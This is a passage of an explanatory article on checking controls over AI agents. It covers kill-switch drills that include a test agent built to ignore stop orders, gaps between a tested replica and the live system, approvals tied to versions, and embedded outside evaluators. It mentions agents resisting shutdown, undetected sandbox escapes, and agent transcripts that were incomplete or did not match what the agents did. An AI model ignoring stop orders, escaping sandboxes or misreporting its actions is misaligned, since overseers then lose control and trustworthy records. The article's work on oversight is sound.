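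The invoice company could start ten agents on the replica, with their subagents and scheduled jobs, and order a stop while several payments were on their way to the imitation bank. Testers would record when the last payment took effect, try every key the agents had used, and wait long enough for any automatic restart. They shouldn't tell the on-call staff when the drill will happen, or it won't show how long people take to respond.

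The article recommends that organisations give agents access to systems only once they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Obedience is useful, but a drill in which every agent obeys doesn't test the kill switch. At least one of the ten agents in the drill should be a test program that ignores the order and keeps sending payments. If the kill switch stops that program too, it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

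Companies can't run enough full drills to demonstrate a low failure rate. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 22%. Drills are useful mainly for finding specific faults that staff can fix, such as a forgotten scheduled job or an out-of-date phone number.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

One objection to all of these tests is that the company may test one set-up and run another. The replica may have stricter permissions than the live system, or lack a connection that somebody added last week. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem for AI developers, whose models, tools and permissions change continually, and argue that an outside evaluator may struggle to verify that a replica matches the company's internal environment.

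The company can't fully answer this objection, but it can reduce the gap between the replica and the live system. It can build the replica from the same files as the live system and compare the fingerprints of the two. It can also run a few harmless checks on the live system, such as the hourly $6,000 test payment to its own account. Other tests, such as corrupting the supplier list, are too dangerous to run on the live system.

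The company also needs a rule for what happens when something changes after the tests. Zabolotnii proposes one in what he calls a runtime assurance contract, a set of conditions that evidence must meet before an agent may act. Like the payment approvals tied to a digest, an approval lapses if the proposed action changes, but it also lapses if the rules or the software change before the agent acts. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the agent has to wait or stop.

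He tested the design on 18 scenarios he had written himself. The full contract produced the required result in all 18, while a variant that accepted old evidence and approvals after a change did so in only 13. In another test, with 72 action attempts written by a language model, the contract made every decision correctly, but so did a conventional program with the same functions.

Tying approvals to versions is therefore a sensible precaution, but no evidence yet shows that the full contract works better than other software with the same checks. Zabolotnii hasn't released the gate used in his main experiment, so others can't repeat the experiment. He also doesn't claim that the results show safety in real use.

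The most direct way to verify the controls is to let outsiders examine the live system. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to that of employees doing similar work. They could check whether each agent's tools, permissions and credentials match its task, whether anyone controls requests for more access, and how long a sandbox escape would go unnoticed.

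Two early trials took place in 2026. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. At least one would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of access is worth having.

The second trial was METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too many to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 and was often unreliable. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing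 from the transcripts, and some of the remaining records didn't match what the agents had done.

Outside assessors can therefore share a company's blind spots if they depend on its records, so anyone assessing the invoice company should get payment records directly from the bank.

Findings also go out of date quickly as the systems change. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But relatively few organisations are qualified to do this work, and nobody has compared the results with those of a good internal audit.

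The terms of access will also affect how much the public can learn. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, as one way to ease companies' fears about their reputations. If companies used these clauses after bad results, the published reports would make their controls look more reliable than they were.
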